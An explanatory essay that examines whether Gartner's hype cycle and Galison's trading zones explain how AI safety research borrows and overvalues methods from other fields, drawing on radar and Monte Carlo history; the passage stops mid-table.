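# Do hype cycles and trading zones explain how borrowed methods enter AI safety?

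## Borrowed methods in AI safety and what it means to overvalue one

AI safety research tries to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence systems. Many of its methods come from neuroscience, statistics, nuclear engineering, the military or medicine. Two models from outside the field could explain what happens to these borrowed methods. In the hype cycle, a curve that the consultancy Gartner draws for new technologies, expectations rise too high, collapse and partly recover. In a trading zone, a concept from the historian of physics Peter Galison, groups with different vocabularies build a limited common language and use it to exchange tools.

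Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This broad definition covers bias and loss of privacy as well as catastrophes. They object to researchers' tendency to confine the field to catastrophic risks from future systems or to treat it as a branch of safety engineering. The engineering view matters for borrowing because anyone who holds it will expect engineers' tools to fit. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) leans toward this view and compares training AI agents in simulated settings to using flight simulators in aviation. Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divide the field's work into four areas: assessing risks,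 building trustworthy systems, controlling systems after deployment, and preparing society for failures and misuse.

Much of this research concerns language models. Most of the definitions here closely follow the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). A language model is an AI model that learns from large amounts of text to perform tasks such as writing, translating or summarising. It learns through training, in which an algorithm uses examples to repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it turns an input into an output, so they change with each input, while the weights stay fixed once training is finished. Interpretability is the study of what a model has learned and why it behaves as it does, often by examining its activations.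 An evaluation is a systematic assessment of a model's performance, capabilities, weaknesses or likely effects.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, points out that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. This partly explains the borrowing. Nobody designed the mechanisms inside a language model, so researchers who want to understand or vouch for a model have good reason to look at disciplines with long practice in studying things they did not design, such as brains, or vouching for things that must not fail, such as reactors.

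### Three kinds of borrowing

A borrowed method is a technique developed in another discipline that researchers then applied to making AI systems safe or judging whether they are safe. Its limits are best known in the discipline it came from, which is called its home discipline. Such borrowing is ordinary in science. *The Flow of Cognitive Goods* (Bod, van Dongen and colleagues, 2019) lists things that move between disciplines, including virtues, institutional practices, concepts, formalisms, methods, material objects and metaphors. One of its examples is factor analysis, a statistical procedure that psychologists use to judge how far different test items measure the same attribute. Geochemists, ecologists, astrophysicists and molecular biologists later adopted it.

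For AI safety it is enough to separate mathematical techniques, professional practices, and names or analogies that arrive alone.

A mathematical technique moves from one field to another as equations. Barez and colleagues note that sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to break a model's activations into simpler components, build directly on decades of work in sparse coding.

A professional practice is borrowed as a set of rules about who must document what, who inspects it, and what happens if the inspection finds a problem. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists several practices that AI could borrow from nuclear safety and biosafety, including planned audits and the principle of keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable", and warns that translating them can be difficult. The risk principle, for example, works only if somebody has the authority to decide what counts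 as reasonable, and a company does not gain that authority by copying the phrase.

A field can borrow a name or analogy from another field without any grounds for applying that field's findings. The term "neural network" is the familiar example. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the network's nodes as "loosely inspired by biological neurons", and a resemblance that loose gives no reason to expect findings about neurons to hold for the nodes.

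Each kind needs its own test, and philosophers of science have worked out the one for mathematics. Humphreys (2019), in *Knowledge Transfer Across Scientific Disciplines*, argues that scientists can sometimes state explicitly what it takes to apply a formal model in a new field, without relying on a sense that the two fields are alike. Herfeld, in *Model Transfer in Science*, explains his position with a model of growing networks. The model assumes that the network keeps adding nodes and that new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Together these assumptions produce a power law, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. Finding a power law in another network does not show that the model applies there, because different assumptions can lead to the same distribution. The researcher has to check the two assumptions themselves. On this view, an analogy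 between the fields or a model's success in its original field is a good reason to try the model, but does not justify trusting it.

Herfeld reports that Houkes and Zwart criticize this position. They studied how equations for predators and prey came to describe the spread of new technologies, and found that a formula can keep some of its interpretation when it moves to a new field, so a borrower takes on more than the mathematics. If they are right, the borrower may have more assumptions to check than the written formula shows.

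When a field borrows a professional practice, we should check whether the institutions that made it work exist in the new setting. We can't check a bare analogy until someone draws a definite claim from it. The same words can describe either kind of borrowing. Casper and Mindermann recommend studying the mental-health effects of AI through "cautious, graduated rollout, as in clinical trials". A developer who adopts a comparison group and rules for stopping early has borrowed a practice from medicine, but one who merely releases the product slowly has borrowed only an analogy.

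### Adaptation and absorption

A borrowed method may not work on language models in its original form. Adaptation is the set of changes that researchers make so that it does. *Model Transfer as a Case of Interdisciplinary Research in Science* (Herfeld and Peruzzi, 2026) sketches a taxonomy of the changes that mathematical models undergo before they apply in a new domain. Anyone can observe adaptation by comparing the original field's description of a method with the description in AI papers and listing what researchers added, dropped or approximated. The dropped items deserve the closest look. For example, if the original proof required independent measurements and AI researchers apply the formula to measurements that depend on one another, the proof no longer applies. The method may still work well, but its users need new evidence that it does.

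A borrowed method is absorbed when it is in routine use and no longer needs its origin to justify it. The sociologist Rudolf Stichweh, whom Bod and colleagues quote, describes borrowing between disciplines as "a gradual process of naturalization", which ends in absorption. By then, researchers use the method in work on other subjects without explaining it, companies write it into procedures and job descriptions, and papers stop citing the home discipline as a reason to trust it. Lin (2021), in *Knowledge Transfer, Templates, and the Spillovers*, proposes "spillovers" as a way to detect justifications that cross from one discipline to another. Applied to AI safety, her idea suggests that a workable sign of absorption is that papers using the method no longer rely on such a justification. A field can make a routine of a weak method, so how widely people use a method and how well it performs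 need separate records.

### How to tell that a method is overvalued

A method is overvalued when people have more confidence in it than fair comparison with simpler alternatives supports at the time. This is a narrower notion than hype. In *Understanding the Problem of "Hype"*, Intemann (2022) defines hype as exaggeration of the positive aspects of science that undermines the goals of science communication in a particular context, and she argues that calling something hype always involves value judgements. Judging a method overvalued requires only a claim about the method, the date of that claim, and a comparison with simpler alternatives.

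Expectations show in papers, money, staff and stated claims, some of which are easy to count. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online publication Transformer, reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose roughly twentyfold in three years. It also reports that the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, which is Transformer's main funder, has spent more than $205 million on groups "navigating transformative AI" since January 2024. Both figures cover far more than any single method, so a study of one borrowed technique has to count the papers that use it, the grants that name it and the people who work on it.

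Such counts are also an ambiguous measure of belief in a method. The interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, quoted in Transformer, said their subfield is popular partly because students need advisers and funders need grant recipients. A laboratory that hires for a method may believe in it or may be seeking grants. Stated claims are better evidence of confidence because they can be compared with results. Claims about a popular method can also be modest. Barez and colleagues, who surveyed a very large literature, write that it is not clear whether current techniques for studying the mechanisms inside models are suitable and sufficient for the failures that matter most.

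A method's value shows in how it performs against a baseline, the simplest method that does the same job. Some kinds of study include a baseline by design. An uplift study, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, compares how people perform a task with an AI system and how they perform it with, say, only an internet connection. But Valenzuela and Harding (2024), in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, summarise research by Shazeda Ahmed that found no consensus among AI safety researchers on how to measure progress. Researchers who do not know the existing methods also cannot use them as baselines. Transformer reports a complaint from researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, that newcomers to interpretability tend to "reinvent" existing methods.

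How good a borrowed method looks depends on the baseline it is compared with, as an invented example shows. Suppose a team adapts a technique from seismology to detect a language model's false answers from its activations. The team tests its detector on 1,000 answers, half of them true and half false, and it labels 900 (90%) correctly. Guessing would score about 50%, so the result looks impressive, and papers and grants follow. Then another researcher tries a simple classifier on the same activations. It multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the products and labels the answer false if the sum passes a threshold. This classifier labels 920 answers (92%) correctly.

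The detector works as well as it did before, still beating guessing by 40 percentage points, but it scores 2 points below the baseline classifier. With 1,000 answers, the standard error of each score is about one point, so a 2-point gap is weak evidence that the classifier is really better. However, there is no longer any evidence that the mathematics from seismology helps to detect false answers.

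The mix of true and false answers in the test also matters. If 900 of the 1,000 answers had been true, a rule that labels every answer true would have scored 90% without using any activations. The comparison should also be fair to the new method, with both methods tested on the same answers and tuned with similar care. If the detector needs no labelled examples and the classifier needs thousands, they do different jobs, and the proper baseline for the detector is the simplest method that also works without labels.

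The definition includes the words "at the time" because whether a claim overvalues a method depends on the evidence available when the claim is made. Before anyone tried the classifier, the team could truthfully write that its detector beat guessing by 40 points. Calling the detector the best way to catch false answers would have been overvaluation even then, because no comparison supported it. The same mistake is less excusable in a paper that reports only the detector's 90% and recommends it for its accuracy after the classifier's 92% is public.

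Being enthusiastic about a borrowed method is not the same as overvaluing it. Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on a method that has a 5% chance of producing a result worth $40 million. The expected return is 0.05 × $40 million, or $2 million, so the bet is good even though it will probably fail. Whether or not the method succeeds, a funder who puts its chance at 50% has overvalued it, and one who puts it at 5% has not.

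A borrowed method's failure therefore doesn't show by itself that anyone overvalued it. If a funder makes twenty independent bets, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36%. If each bet had a 50% chance of success, the chance would be about one in a million. Twenty straight failures are thus strong evidence against a claim of 50% odds but are consistent with a claim of 5% odds. This comparison is possible only if someone recorded the odds beforehand. Otherwise, the wording of the early claims is the best substitute.

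These measures make it possible to check whether the hype cycle and the trading zone describe what happened to the methods AI safety borrowed. If the hype cycle describes a case, stated claims should have run well ahead of performance against baselines, then dropped, then partly recovered as people learned what the method was good for. If the trading zone does, there should be signs of a working language between the home discipline and AI researchers, and methods should have fared better where such a language existed. It is harder to tell whether either model predicts anything. In hindsight, a curve without dates will fit almost any history that contains a disappointment. To be useful to a funder or a researcher, a model would have to predict, at the height of the enthusiasm, which methods will recover and which will drop out of use.

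## The hype cycle and how often technologies follow it

Gartner draws the hype cycle for companies deciding when to buy a new technology. The curve's thirty-year record with products such as speech recognition and Bluetooth headsets is a guide to how far to trust it for research methods.

### How Gartner makes the chart

Jackie Fenn drew the hype cycle curve in 1995, during her first year as an analyst at Gartner. She had noticed the same sequence in one technology after another: excitement, then disappointment, then a slower recovery. She based the names of the stages on *The Pilgrim's Progress*, John Bunyan's seventeenth-century allegory of a traveller who struggles through places like the Slough of Despond before reaching the Celestial City. She also drew on economists' theories of repeating long waves of growth and decline, but her curve levels off after the recovery instead of repeating.

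For much of the twentieth century, people treated hype as a nuisance or even a danger, according to *After Hype*, a book by the University of Edinburgh researchers Pollock and Williams. Fenn's drawing made hype something managers could plan around. She published it as a single research note, but clients kept asking for an update, and Gartner now revises a family of charts every year.

Each technology appears as a dot on the line, and analysts position it by judgement rather than with a formula. According to the company's own guide, *Understanding Gartner's Hype Cycles* (Linden and Fenn, 2003), they assess hype and maturity together, giving hype more weight on the left of the chart and maturity more weight on the right. Gartner analysts have said in interviews that each dot has an owner, who gathers vendors' briefings, clients' experiences, press coverage and Google search trends, and then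 defends a position for the dot against colleagues. The largest charts can involve about 400 people.

Some of the analysts' habits limit what anyone can learn from old charts. They try never to move a dot backwards, because that would mean admitting a mistake, although they moved two AI entries backwards in 2024. They also used to keep favourite technologies on a chart for many years, so they introduced a three-year limit to make room for new ones. Linden and Fenn say that a normal technology takes five to eight years to travel the curve, so nobody can follow one the whole way on a single chart. When a dot disappears, the technology may have succeeded, failed or reached the three-year limit.

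### The five stages

The first stage is the technology trigger, which is a breakthrough, public demonstration or press release that attracts publicity. Usually only laboratory prototypes exist at this point. Articles about the technology's possible effects then multiply, and the first products appear. These are expensive and hard to use. Linden and Fenn's example is the Bluetooth headset, which cost $200 in 2002, although they expected the chip inside to eventually cost about $5.

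At the peak of inflated expectations, small vendors crowd into the market to profit from the attention. Many companies look into the technology, but hardly any have adopted it. The peak ends because buyers try to do more with the early products than they can handle, and the press reports the problems.

In the trough of disillusionment, some trials fail publicly, reporters lose interest and vendors merge or close. Fewer than 5% of potential users have adopted the technology. The surviving vendors are already using complaints from early customers to improve their products, which is supposed to lead the technology out of the trough.

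On the slope of enlightenment, a wider range of companies learns where the technology helps and where it doesn't. Second- and third-generation products need less customisation, and adoption climbs towards 30%. The plateau of productivity begins at about that level, when mainstream buyers accept the benefits and adoption grows fastest. The plateau's height depends on whether the technology suits many users or only a niche.

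Linden and Fenn think most technologies follow the hype cycle because "the invariant in the equation is people, not the technology". That explains the first half of the curve better than the second. People's excitability could produce a peak and a crash for almost any new technology, but a recovery also requires the product to improve.

### One axis for two quantities

The vertical axis of the curve has no settled meaning. Linden and Fenn label it "visibility", while other versions label it "expectations". Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, count this ambiguity among the model's main weaknesses. Visibility is how much people talk about a technology, and expectations are what they believe it will do. The two can move in opposite directions. A scandal, for example, raises visibility and lowers expectations. Visibility can also fall even as a technology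 succeeds. Linden and Fenn note that once a technology has millions of users, only a few specialist magazines still write about it. Those users may be more confident in it than before, so expectations could stay high while press coverage fell almost to zero.

Gartner built the hype cycle by joining a bell-shaped curve of enthusiasm on the left to a curve of improving performance on the right. The height of the resulting line measures attention at one end and usefulness at the other. Linden and Fenn also let each technology have its own scale, based on its importance to business and society, so a researcher can compare the shapes of two curves but not their heights.

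Generative AI shows that spending on a technology can keep rising while attitudes towards it cool. In August 2024, after the worst stock-market fall in two years, Fortune (2024) reported that Gartner had generative AI past its peak and heading for the trough, amid a growing sense that the bubble had begun to deflate. Two years later, a Gartner forecast summarised in TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026* placed it clearly in the trough, but also put worldwide AI spending for the year at $2.7 trillion and predicted growth of 117% for generative AI models. Gartner's 2024 chart was therefore a good guide to later attitudes, at least by its own judgement, but a very poor guide to spending.

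A technology's position on the chart can also depend on its name. *Newオンプレミス、RAG、SREはもう“幻滅期”* (ITmedia, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Gartner's Japanese branch put "frontier AI", meaning the most advanced AI models, at the peak of its chart for cloud computing and AI. Most of those models are generative, so much the same technology can be at the peak under one name and in the trough under another.

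### The S-curve of adoption

An older model, the S-curve, avoids the problem of the axis by counting users. Everett Rogers set it out in *Diffusion of Innovations* in 1962. It plots the share of possible adopters who have taken up an innovation, which grows slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again when few people are left to adopt it. Rogers divided adopters, from earliest to latest, into innovators, early adopters, an early majority, a late majority and laggards.

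Imitation alone is enough to make new adoption rise and then fall. Suppose people adopt a technology after hearing about it from a user. The rate of new adoption is then proportional to the share of people who use the technology multiplied by the share who do not. When 5% use it, this gives 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.05. At 50% the result is 0.25, so adoption spreads about five times as fast, and at 95% the rate falls back to what it was at 5%.

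This model explains little about the period before anyone has adopted, when most of the hype cycle takes place, because there are no users to imitate. Shi and Herniman connect the two models by dividing expectations into emotional and logical ones. Emotional expectations are vague hopes or fears about what an innovation might mean. They spread fast because accepting them takes little effort, and people drop them just as fast. Logical expectations are specific claims about what an innovation will do fairly soon. They spread slowly because somebody has to work them out, but this gets easier as the technology improves. Early adopters rely on logical expectations, and once their purchases go well, other people imitate them and the S-curve begins.

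The hype curve is then the sum of two curves, one that rises and falls quickly and one that rises slowly. The invented numbers below show how the total depends on the slow curve.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional expectations | 10 | 60 | 25 | 10 | 5 |
| Logical expectations, growing slowly | 0 | 5 | 15 | 30 | 50 |
| **Total** | 10 | 65 | 40 | 40 | 55 |
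| Logical expectations, hardly growing | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | 10 | 65 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Logical expectations, growing fast | 0 | 5 | 45 | 65 | 80 |
| **Total** | 10 | 65 | 70 | 75 | 85 |

Only the first total follows Gartner's curve. The second crashes and never recovers, and the third has no trough. All three look the same for the first two years, when an investor would most want to tell them apart.

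Shi and Herniman applied their account to impact investing, the practice of putting money into businesses that address social or environmental problems. They interviewed experts about its history from 2005 to 2018 and sorted the events they recalled by whether they appealed to emotion or to logic. Positive emotional expectations peaked around 2009 and then declined, while logical ones rose steadily. The account predicts this pattern, but the support is weak because this is a single case and experts who know how impact investing developed may remember the early years as more naive than they were.

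### Tests against the record

Researchers have tested the curve in several ways, and the results depend a good deal on what they counted. In *The hype cycle model* (2016), Dedehayir and Steinert looked for hype cycles in Gartner's own technology databases and reported "incongruences" with what Gartner had published. They suggest that researchers look for peaks, disappointments and recoveries within ordinary life-cycle models, without assuming that one implies the others. The result is more damaging because the data came from Gartner, whose analysts place technologies by reference to the curve, so the pattern should have been clearest there.

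Shi and Herniman describe a 2012 study with a more favourable result. In it, Alkemade and Suurs collected several thousand public statements, made from 2000 to 2008, about the prospects of three new fuel technologies in the Netherlands. They recorded whether each statement was positive or negative, how specific it was, whether it concerned the near or distant future, and who made it. Shi and Herniman call all three technologies biofuels in one place but elsewhere refer to natural gas and hydrogen, so the study probably covered alternative fuels more broadly. Positive statements outnumbered negative ones, and their number over time resembled a hype cycle. All three technologies showed signs of the pattern. For natural gas and hydrogen, the number of specific or short-term statements rose and fell sharply early on and did not stay high until several years later.

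A major strength of this study is that it measures expectations directly. But it covers only nine years, which is a short time in which to see a fuel rise, fall and recover. The three technologies also shared a country and a period, so they are weaker evidence than three independent confirmations would be, because a change in Dutch energy policy or the oil price could have affected all of them at once.

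Van Lente and colleagues counted *New York Times* articles about internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and Shi and Herniman report that they found three dramatically different curves. Coverage of gene therapy took twenty years to peak, and its second peak was more than 20% higher than its first. Someone who saw coverage fall after the first peak could not have known that a higher one would follow.

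Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, could not find a retrospective review of the old hype cycle charts, so he wrote one, *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (2016), which Machine Learning Times republished. The technologies on the first chart, from 1995, fared very differently. Object-oriented programming, a way of organising software, became too common to remark on. Emergent computing vanished from public view. Speech recognition looked almost finished but took decades longer to mature. Mullany's firm, Icon Ventures, said the charts' predictions had held up "not that well". *Worth Reading* (2020), a blog post that summarises his conclusions, adds that many technologies died, and that observers failed to notice some major ones even as they became mainstream. Gartner's analysts admit that they overlooked the smartphone, and they now use that mistake as a warning when training new colleagues.

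None of these studies yields a rate at which technologies complete the curve, and that rate depends on which technologies are counted. Suppose that 200 technologies appear. Eighty peak and crash, and 30 of those recover. Another 70 come into wide use without a crash, and the remaining 50 disappear without attracting attention. The full curve then describes 15% of all the technologies (30 of 200), 30% of the successful ones (30 of 100) and 37.5% of those that crashed (30 of 80). Someone wondering whether to stay with a technology in the trough needs the last figure. Studies that begin with famous cases of hype can't provide it, because researchers are more likely to remember a crash if the technology later recovered.

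### Booms, busts and the missing branch

Fenn defends the chart as a reflection of something real, pointing out that people have had booms and busts throughout history, with tulips and railways among the best-known examples. She is right that such episodes happen, and the Dutch fuels study supports her. But the historical examples support only the curve's peak and trough, because a speculative price that soars and collapses need not recover.

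Critics object that the hype cycle chart shows only recovery after the trough. One reader who shared Mullany's *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* suggested adding a second line that forks from the trough down to failure. A manager who sees a struggling technology on the existing chart could reasonably conclude that it will recover with time.

Gartner's text is more careful than its picture. Linden and Fenn describe the pattern of excitement and disillusionment as inevitable, but they do not say the same of recovery. They list technologies that depart from the curve:

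- "Fast-track" technologies, such as text messaging, skip the peak and the trough.
- "Phoenix" technologies, such as artificial intelligence, go round repeatedly.
- "Ghost" technologies work but find too few users.
- "Extinct" ones lose to a competitor before they reach the plateau.

These exceptions answer the complaint that Gartner ignores failure, but they seriously weaken the model. Linden and Fenn put video on demand among the ghosts and also among the "long-fuse" technologies that take a decade or two to mature. The first label would have fit if video on demand had disappeared, and the second fits because it became an ordinary way to watch television. With enough categories, the guide can fit any outcome after the event, so the model doesn't predict which one will occur.

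The hype cycle holds up only as a modest claim about attitudes. Early enthusiasm for a new technology often exceeds what its first versions can do, and disappointment often follows. Some of the fall in enthusiasm needs no special explanation, because people pick out the peak for being unusually high, and unusually high values tend to be followed by lower ones. The evidence that we should then expect a recovery is much weaker.

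### How the chart could help produce its own pattern

Gartner's charts may affect the technologies they track, because people who read them also decide what to fund. In *Believe the hype*, from the public broadcaster WHYY, Gartner analyst Hung LeHong says the buyers of the $7,500 version of the report are mostly entrepreneurs, large companies and perhaps hedge funds. Some large American banks have used the charts to help allocate their innovation budgets, and some vendors change their plans in response to them. When Gartner dropped "big data" from a chart, people in that industry publicly wondered whether their technology was failing.

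According to Linden and Fenn, the rise is a good time for venture capitalists to invest, the peak may be a time to sell, and shares are cheap in the trough. In *Machine Learning Meets the Lean Startup* (2016), Steve Blank, an entrepreneur who writes about start-ups, likewise says that the peak gives founders and investors a few years to sell a company at an inflated price, because large firms are racing to avoid being left behind. He cites a count of nearly 140 acquisitions of machine-intelligence companies since 2011, including more than 40 in 2016.

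Such behaviour could bring about the trough. Suppose analysts place a technology just past its peak. Investors who know the curve expect a fall and stop funding new companies. Cautious customers wait for better products. Young vendors that would have survived another year run out of money, newspapers report the closures, and analysts who read the reports move the technology into the trough. Later, investors looking for bargains fund the survivors because they expect the slope to come next. Each step matches the chart, even if the technology is no worse than before.

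Belief in the curve could also lower its peak, because some investors who expect a crash will sell early or never buy. The chart could therefore deepen troughs while lowering peaks, and the curve's shape alone doesn't show which effect is stronger. A better test would compare technologies with similar funding and press coverage, some that Gartner charted and some that it left out. If funding fell more sharply for the charted ones after publication, the chart probably contributed. It cannot be the whole cause of the pattern, since railway investment boomed and crashed long before the chart appeared in 1995.

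### What the model must predict about a research method

A research method has no price or market share, and nobody keeps a list of its possible users, so Gartner's thresholds of 5% and 30% adoption can't be applied to it. Recovery from the trough also works differently. Products recover because vendors sell improved versions to customers. The nearest equivalent for a borrowed method is adaptation, which somebody has to fund after the excitement has passed.

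Studies of management methods are more relevant to methods borrowed by AI safety than studies of headsets are, and they give the hype cycle little support. Carson and colleagues, whom Shi and Herniman cite, found significantly different curves for several management fashions, including quality circles, in which groups of workers meet to solve problems. Westphal and colleagues studied how 2,700 American hospitals took up total quality management, a programme for improving an organisation's work. Early adopters tailored it to their own problems, while later ones increasingly copied the standard version. A method can therefore keep spreading because using it looks respectable, regardless of how well it works.

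Testing the hype cycle first requires a fixed measure. Stated claims about a method are again a better measure than the number of papers on it. The number of papers on sparse autoencoders, for example, could fall because researchers had abandoned the method or because it had become a routine part of their work.

To be testable, the model also needs dates and a cause. It might predict that claims about a method will weaken within three years of their peak because the method does poorly against baselines, and that within eight years the method will beat the baseline at some specific job. If researchers lost interest only because a newer method came along, the curve might have the right shape, but Gartner's explanation for it would be wrong. If the method didn't beat the baseline at any job by the eighth year, the prediction would have failed, even if the method were labeled a ghost.

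Even then the curve would not help anyone choose between methods, because it is the same for all of them. In Linden and Fenn, only the list of signs that a technology will move quickly or slowly could distinguish one method from another. Technologies move quickly when they are valuable, simple to use and compatible with existing infrastructure. They move slowly when they depend on scarce skills, new regulation or advances in basic science, or when fascination with them far exceeds what they can do. For methods, this suggests that a technique any engineer can run on existing software should become routine without much of a trough, while one that needs a new regulator or a new science should take a decade or more. A researcher could test this by scoring twenty methods on these signs while enthusiasm for them is at its height, publishing the scores, and checking eight years later whether they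 predicted the survivors any better than giving every method the same odds.

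## Trading zones and how groups with different languages exchange methods

Gartner's curve tracks people's opinions of a technology, but not how the technology gets from its developers to its users. Galison studied that transfer in twentieth-century physics, where theorists, experimenters and instrument builders exchanged results and tools even though they often meant different things by the same words.

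### The problem of rival vocabularies

In the 1960s, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that scientists on opposite sides of a revolution can't fully translate each other's terms. Followers of Newton and Einstein both talk about "mass", but on Kuhn's view nobody can fully state one group's concept in the other's language. Philosophers call such vocabularies incommensurable.

Kuhn had identified scientific communities partly by their separate journals, conferences and beliefs about what exists. Galison noticed that theorists and experimenters within physics differed on all of these. If separate communities couldn't understand each other, physicists should have had trouble working together even in years without a scientific revolution.

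In *Trading Zone*, Galison uses early measurements of the electron to explain how groups with different languages managed to work together. Max Abraham and Hendrik Lorentz both believed that the electron's mass came entirely from its electromagnetic field, but Abraham took the electron to be a rigid sphere, while Lorentz thought it flattened as it moved. Einstein set aside the electron's structure and started from how clocks and rulers measure time and distance. The three disagreed about what mass was, but they all accepted that experimenters could test their theories by deflecting fast electrons with electric and magnetic fields. When one set of results went against Lorentz, he wrote that he had to abandon his hypothesis. Einstein doubted that the experiment had been done properly but never called it irrelevant.

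A trading zone is a setting in which groups coordinate their work without agreeing on what it means. Galison borrowed the idea from anthropologists, who often study trade between peoples with little in common. In the Cauca Valley of Colombia, some peasants believed that a banknote secretly baptised in place of a child would return to its owner and bring other notes with it, while the landowners thought of money as neutral capital. A peasant could still buy eggs in a landowner's shop, because the two only had to agree on the exchange. In physics, a theorist may be certain that a particle exists because her whole theory requires it, while the experimenter who receives her prediction adds it to a list of things to check.

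### Wartime radar

In late 1940, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology set up the Radiation Laboratory to develop radar around a British device that produced microwaves. The laboratory had a group for each of the five electronic parts of a radar set, and physicists and engineers sat at neighbouring desks. One physicist complained that seminars left out too much detail and that people didn't read the reports. He thought physicists would learn new circuits faster by working in the same group as the people who built them.

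The engineers' usual rules for calculating circuits failed for microwaves, whose wavelength is about the size of an ordinary electrical component. Energy that should have stayed in the wires radiated away. The theorists could describe microwaves with Maxwell's equations, the general laws of electromagnetism, but nobody could solve them for every new piece of equipment.

The theorist Julian Schwinger and his co-workers began by deriving practical rules from Maxwell's equations. Schwinger then adopted an engineers' technique, the equivalent circuit. An engineer who wants to know how a loudspeaker affects an amplifier can replace the loudspeaker on paper with a few simple components that have the same effect on the rest of the circuit, without calculating how its cone moves. Schwinger treated the hollow pipes that carry microwaves in the same way. He worked out the fields in a pipe, kept only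 the relation between what went in and what came out, and expressed it as a circuit that engineers could handle with ordinary algebra.

Galison doesn't count this as translation, because the new terms had no counterpart in either group's earlier vocabulary. A "voltage" in a microwave pipe wasn't quite the voltage that radio engineers knew, and the theorists' older calculations hadn't used it.

The exchange also changed theoretical physics. After the war, Schwinger worked on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Nobody could calculate what happened at arbitrarily high energies, so he put the unknown details into a few parameters and calculated only what an experiment could measure, much as he had replaced the fields in a pipe with a circuit. This procedure, called renormalisation, gives finite and precise predictions. Schwinger later credited his radar work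 with leading him to it. In *Trading with the Enemy*, Galison writes that Sin-Itiro Tomonaga, who worked on radar in Japan and reached similar results, also called his wartime work important. Such recollections are weak evidence on their own, but two physicists on opposite sides of a war are less likely to have made the same mistake.

### Monte Carlo simulation

Monte Carlo simulation came out of work on nuclear weapons in the 1940s. Physicists wanted to know how neutrons would spread through a material in which each neutron might bounce, disappear or release more neutrons. No formula gave the answer, so they followed one imaginary neutron at a time, used random numbers to decide what happened to it at each step, and counted the results.

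Suppose a wall has three layers and each layer stops half of the neutrons that reach it. Then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, get through. A simulation would toss a coin for each neutron at each layer it reaches. If 1,000 neutrons entered, about 125 would get through, give or take about 10. This wall doesn't need a simulation, but the same procedure still works when neutrons change speed and direction and the arithmetic becomes impossible.

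Specialists could each contribute to such a simulation in their own terms. A theorist could supply the probabilities, a statistician could estimate the error, and an engineer could thicken the wall and run the program again. An experimenter could treat the output like detector readings. According to *Complex Systems Science* (Grauwin, Beslon and colleagues, 2012), Galison found that Monte Carlo simulation became a trading language between theorists, experimenters, instrument makers, chemists and mechanical engineers. They could all use the procedure without deciding whether a simulation was a calculation or a kind of experiment.

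Simulation eventually became a specialism that students could learn as a subject, whereas its first users had needed it to talk to one another. Galison describes computation as a distinct part of physics, alongside theory, experiment and instrument making, with its own regular workshops.

### Pidgins, creoles and smaller kinds of contact

Galison took his names for these stages from linguistics. A pidgin is a reduced language that groups build from parts of their own languages to deal with each other, and nobody speaks it as a mother tongue. A creole is a pidgin that has grown rich enough for children to learn as their first language. His main example of such growth comes from Papua New Guinea, where the Motu people used a simplified version of their language to trade pots and sea products. The colonial police adopted and enlarged it to help them govern, and former prisoners took it home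 to their villages.

In science, the first stage may be only a few shared terms, which Galison calls a jargon. Biochemistry developed into a creole, since students can now train in it without first becoming biologists or chemists. But many exchanges end early. Galison mentions Korean-English pidgins that vanished after the Korean War, and "neutronics", a field that nuclear scientists, engineers and health physicists hoped to establish after 1945.

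The smallest trading zone he describes consisted of one number. Around 1990, mathematicians counting curves on a certain surface got 2,682,549,425 for curves of degree three. Physicists studying string theory got 317,206,375 by a method the mathematicians found incomprehensible. The mathematicians then found an error in their computer program, and the corrected program gave the physicists' number. Joint papers, conferences and graduate programmes followed. Neither group had to understand the other's method to see that it had passed a hard test, so a good baseline can itself start an exchange.

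The reduced language can also leave out things that its users need. In the 1960s, James Bjorken and Sidney Drell wrote a two-volume textbook on particle physics. The first volume, written with experimenters in mind, taught rules for calculating with diagrams, which they called a "bag of tricks". The proofs and the harder cases went into the second volume. Experimenters could do elaborate and correct calculations with the first volume alone but had less help in recognising a case the rules didn't cover. The same can happen with a borrowed method, because a short recipe is easier to pass on than the conditions under which it works.

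Some groups cooperate with even less shared language. The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer introduced the term "boundary object" for something that several groups share but each understands in its own way. In Galison's summary of their 1989 study, amateurs in California collected plants and animals to document the state's wildlife, and professionals in different fields used the specimens for different purposes. The collection didn't lead to a new discipline. Galison sees a boundary object as a trading language with words but hardly any grammar.

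Interactional expertise, a concept from the sociologist Harry Collins, is at the other extreme because it consists entirely of language. It is the ability to talk like a specialist without being able to do the specialist's work. Collins studied gravitational-wave physics, and his test is whether an outsider can pass for a physicist in conversation, as long as nobody asks for mathematics or laboratory work. This fluency could help an AI researcher learn why statisticians distrust a formula in certain cases, but it wouldn't enable the researcher to repair it.

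### Merging and coercion

Galison's examples mostly involve people who choose to cooperate and end up with a shared language. In *Trading zones revisited*, Collins, Evans and Gorman (2017) treat this as one of several kinds of trading zone, which they classify by how far the groups merge and how far one group coerces the other.

| | Mostly voluntary | Mostly coerced |
|---|---|---|
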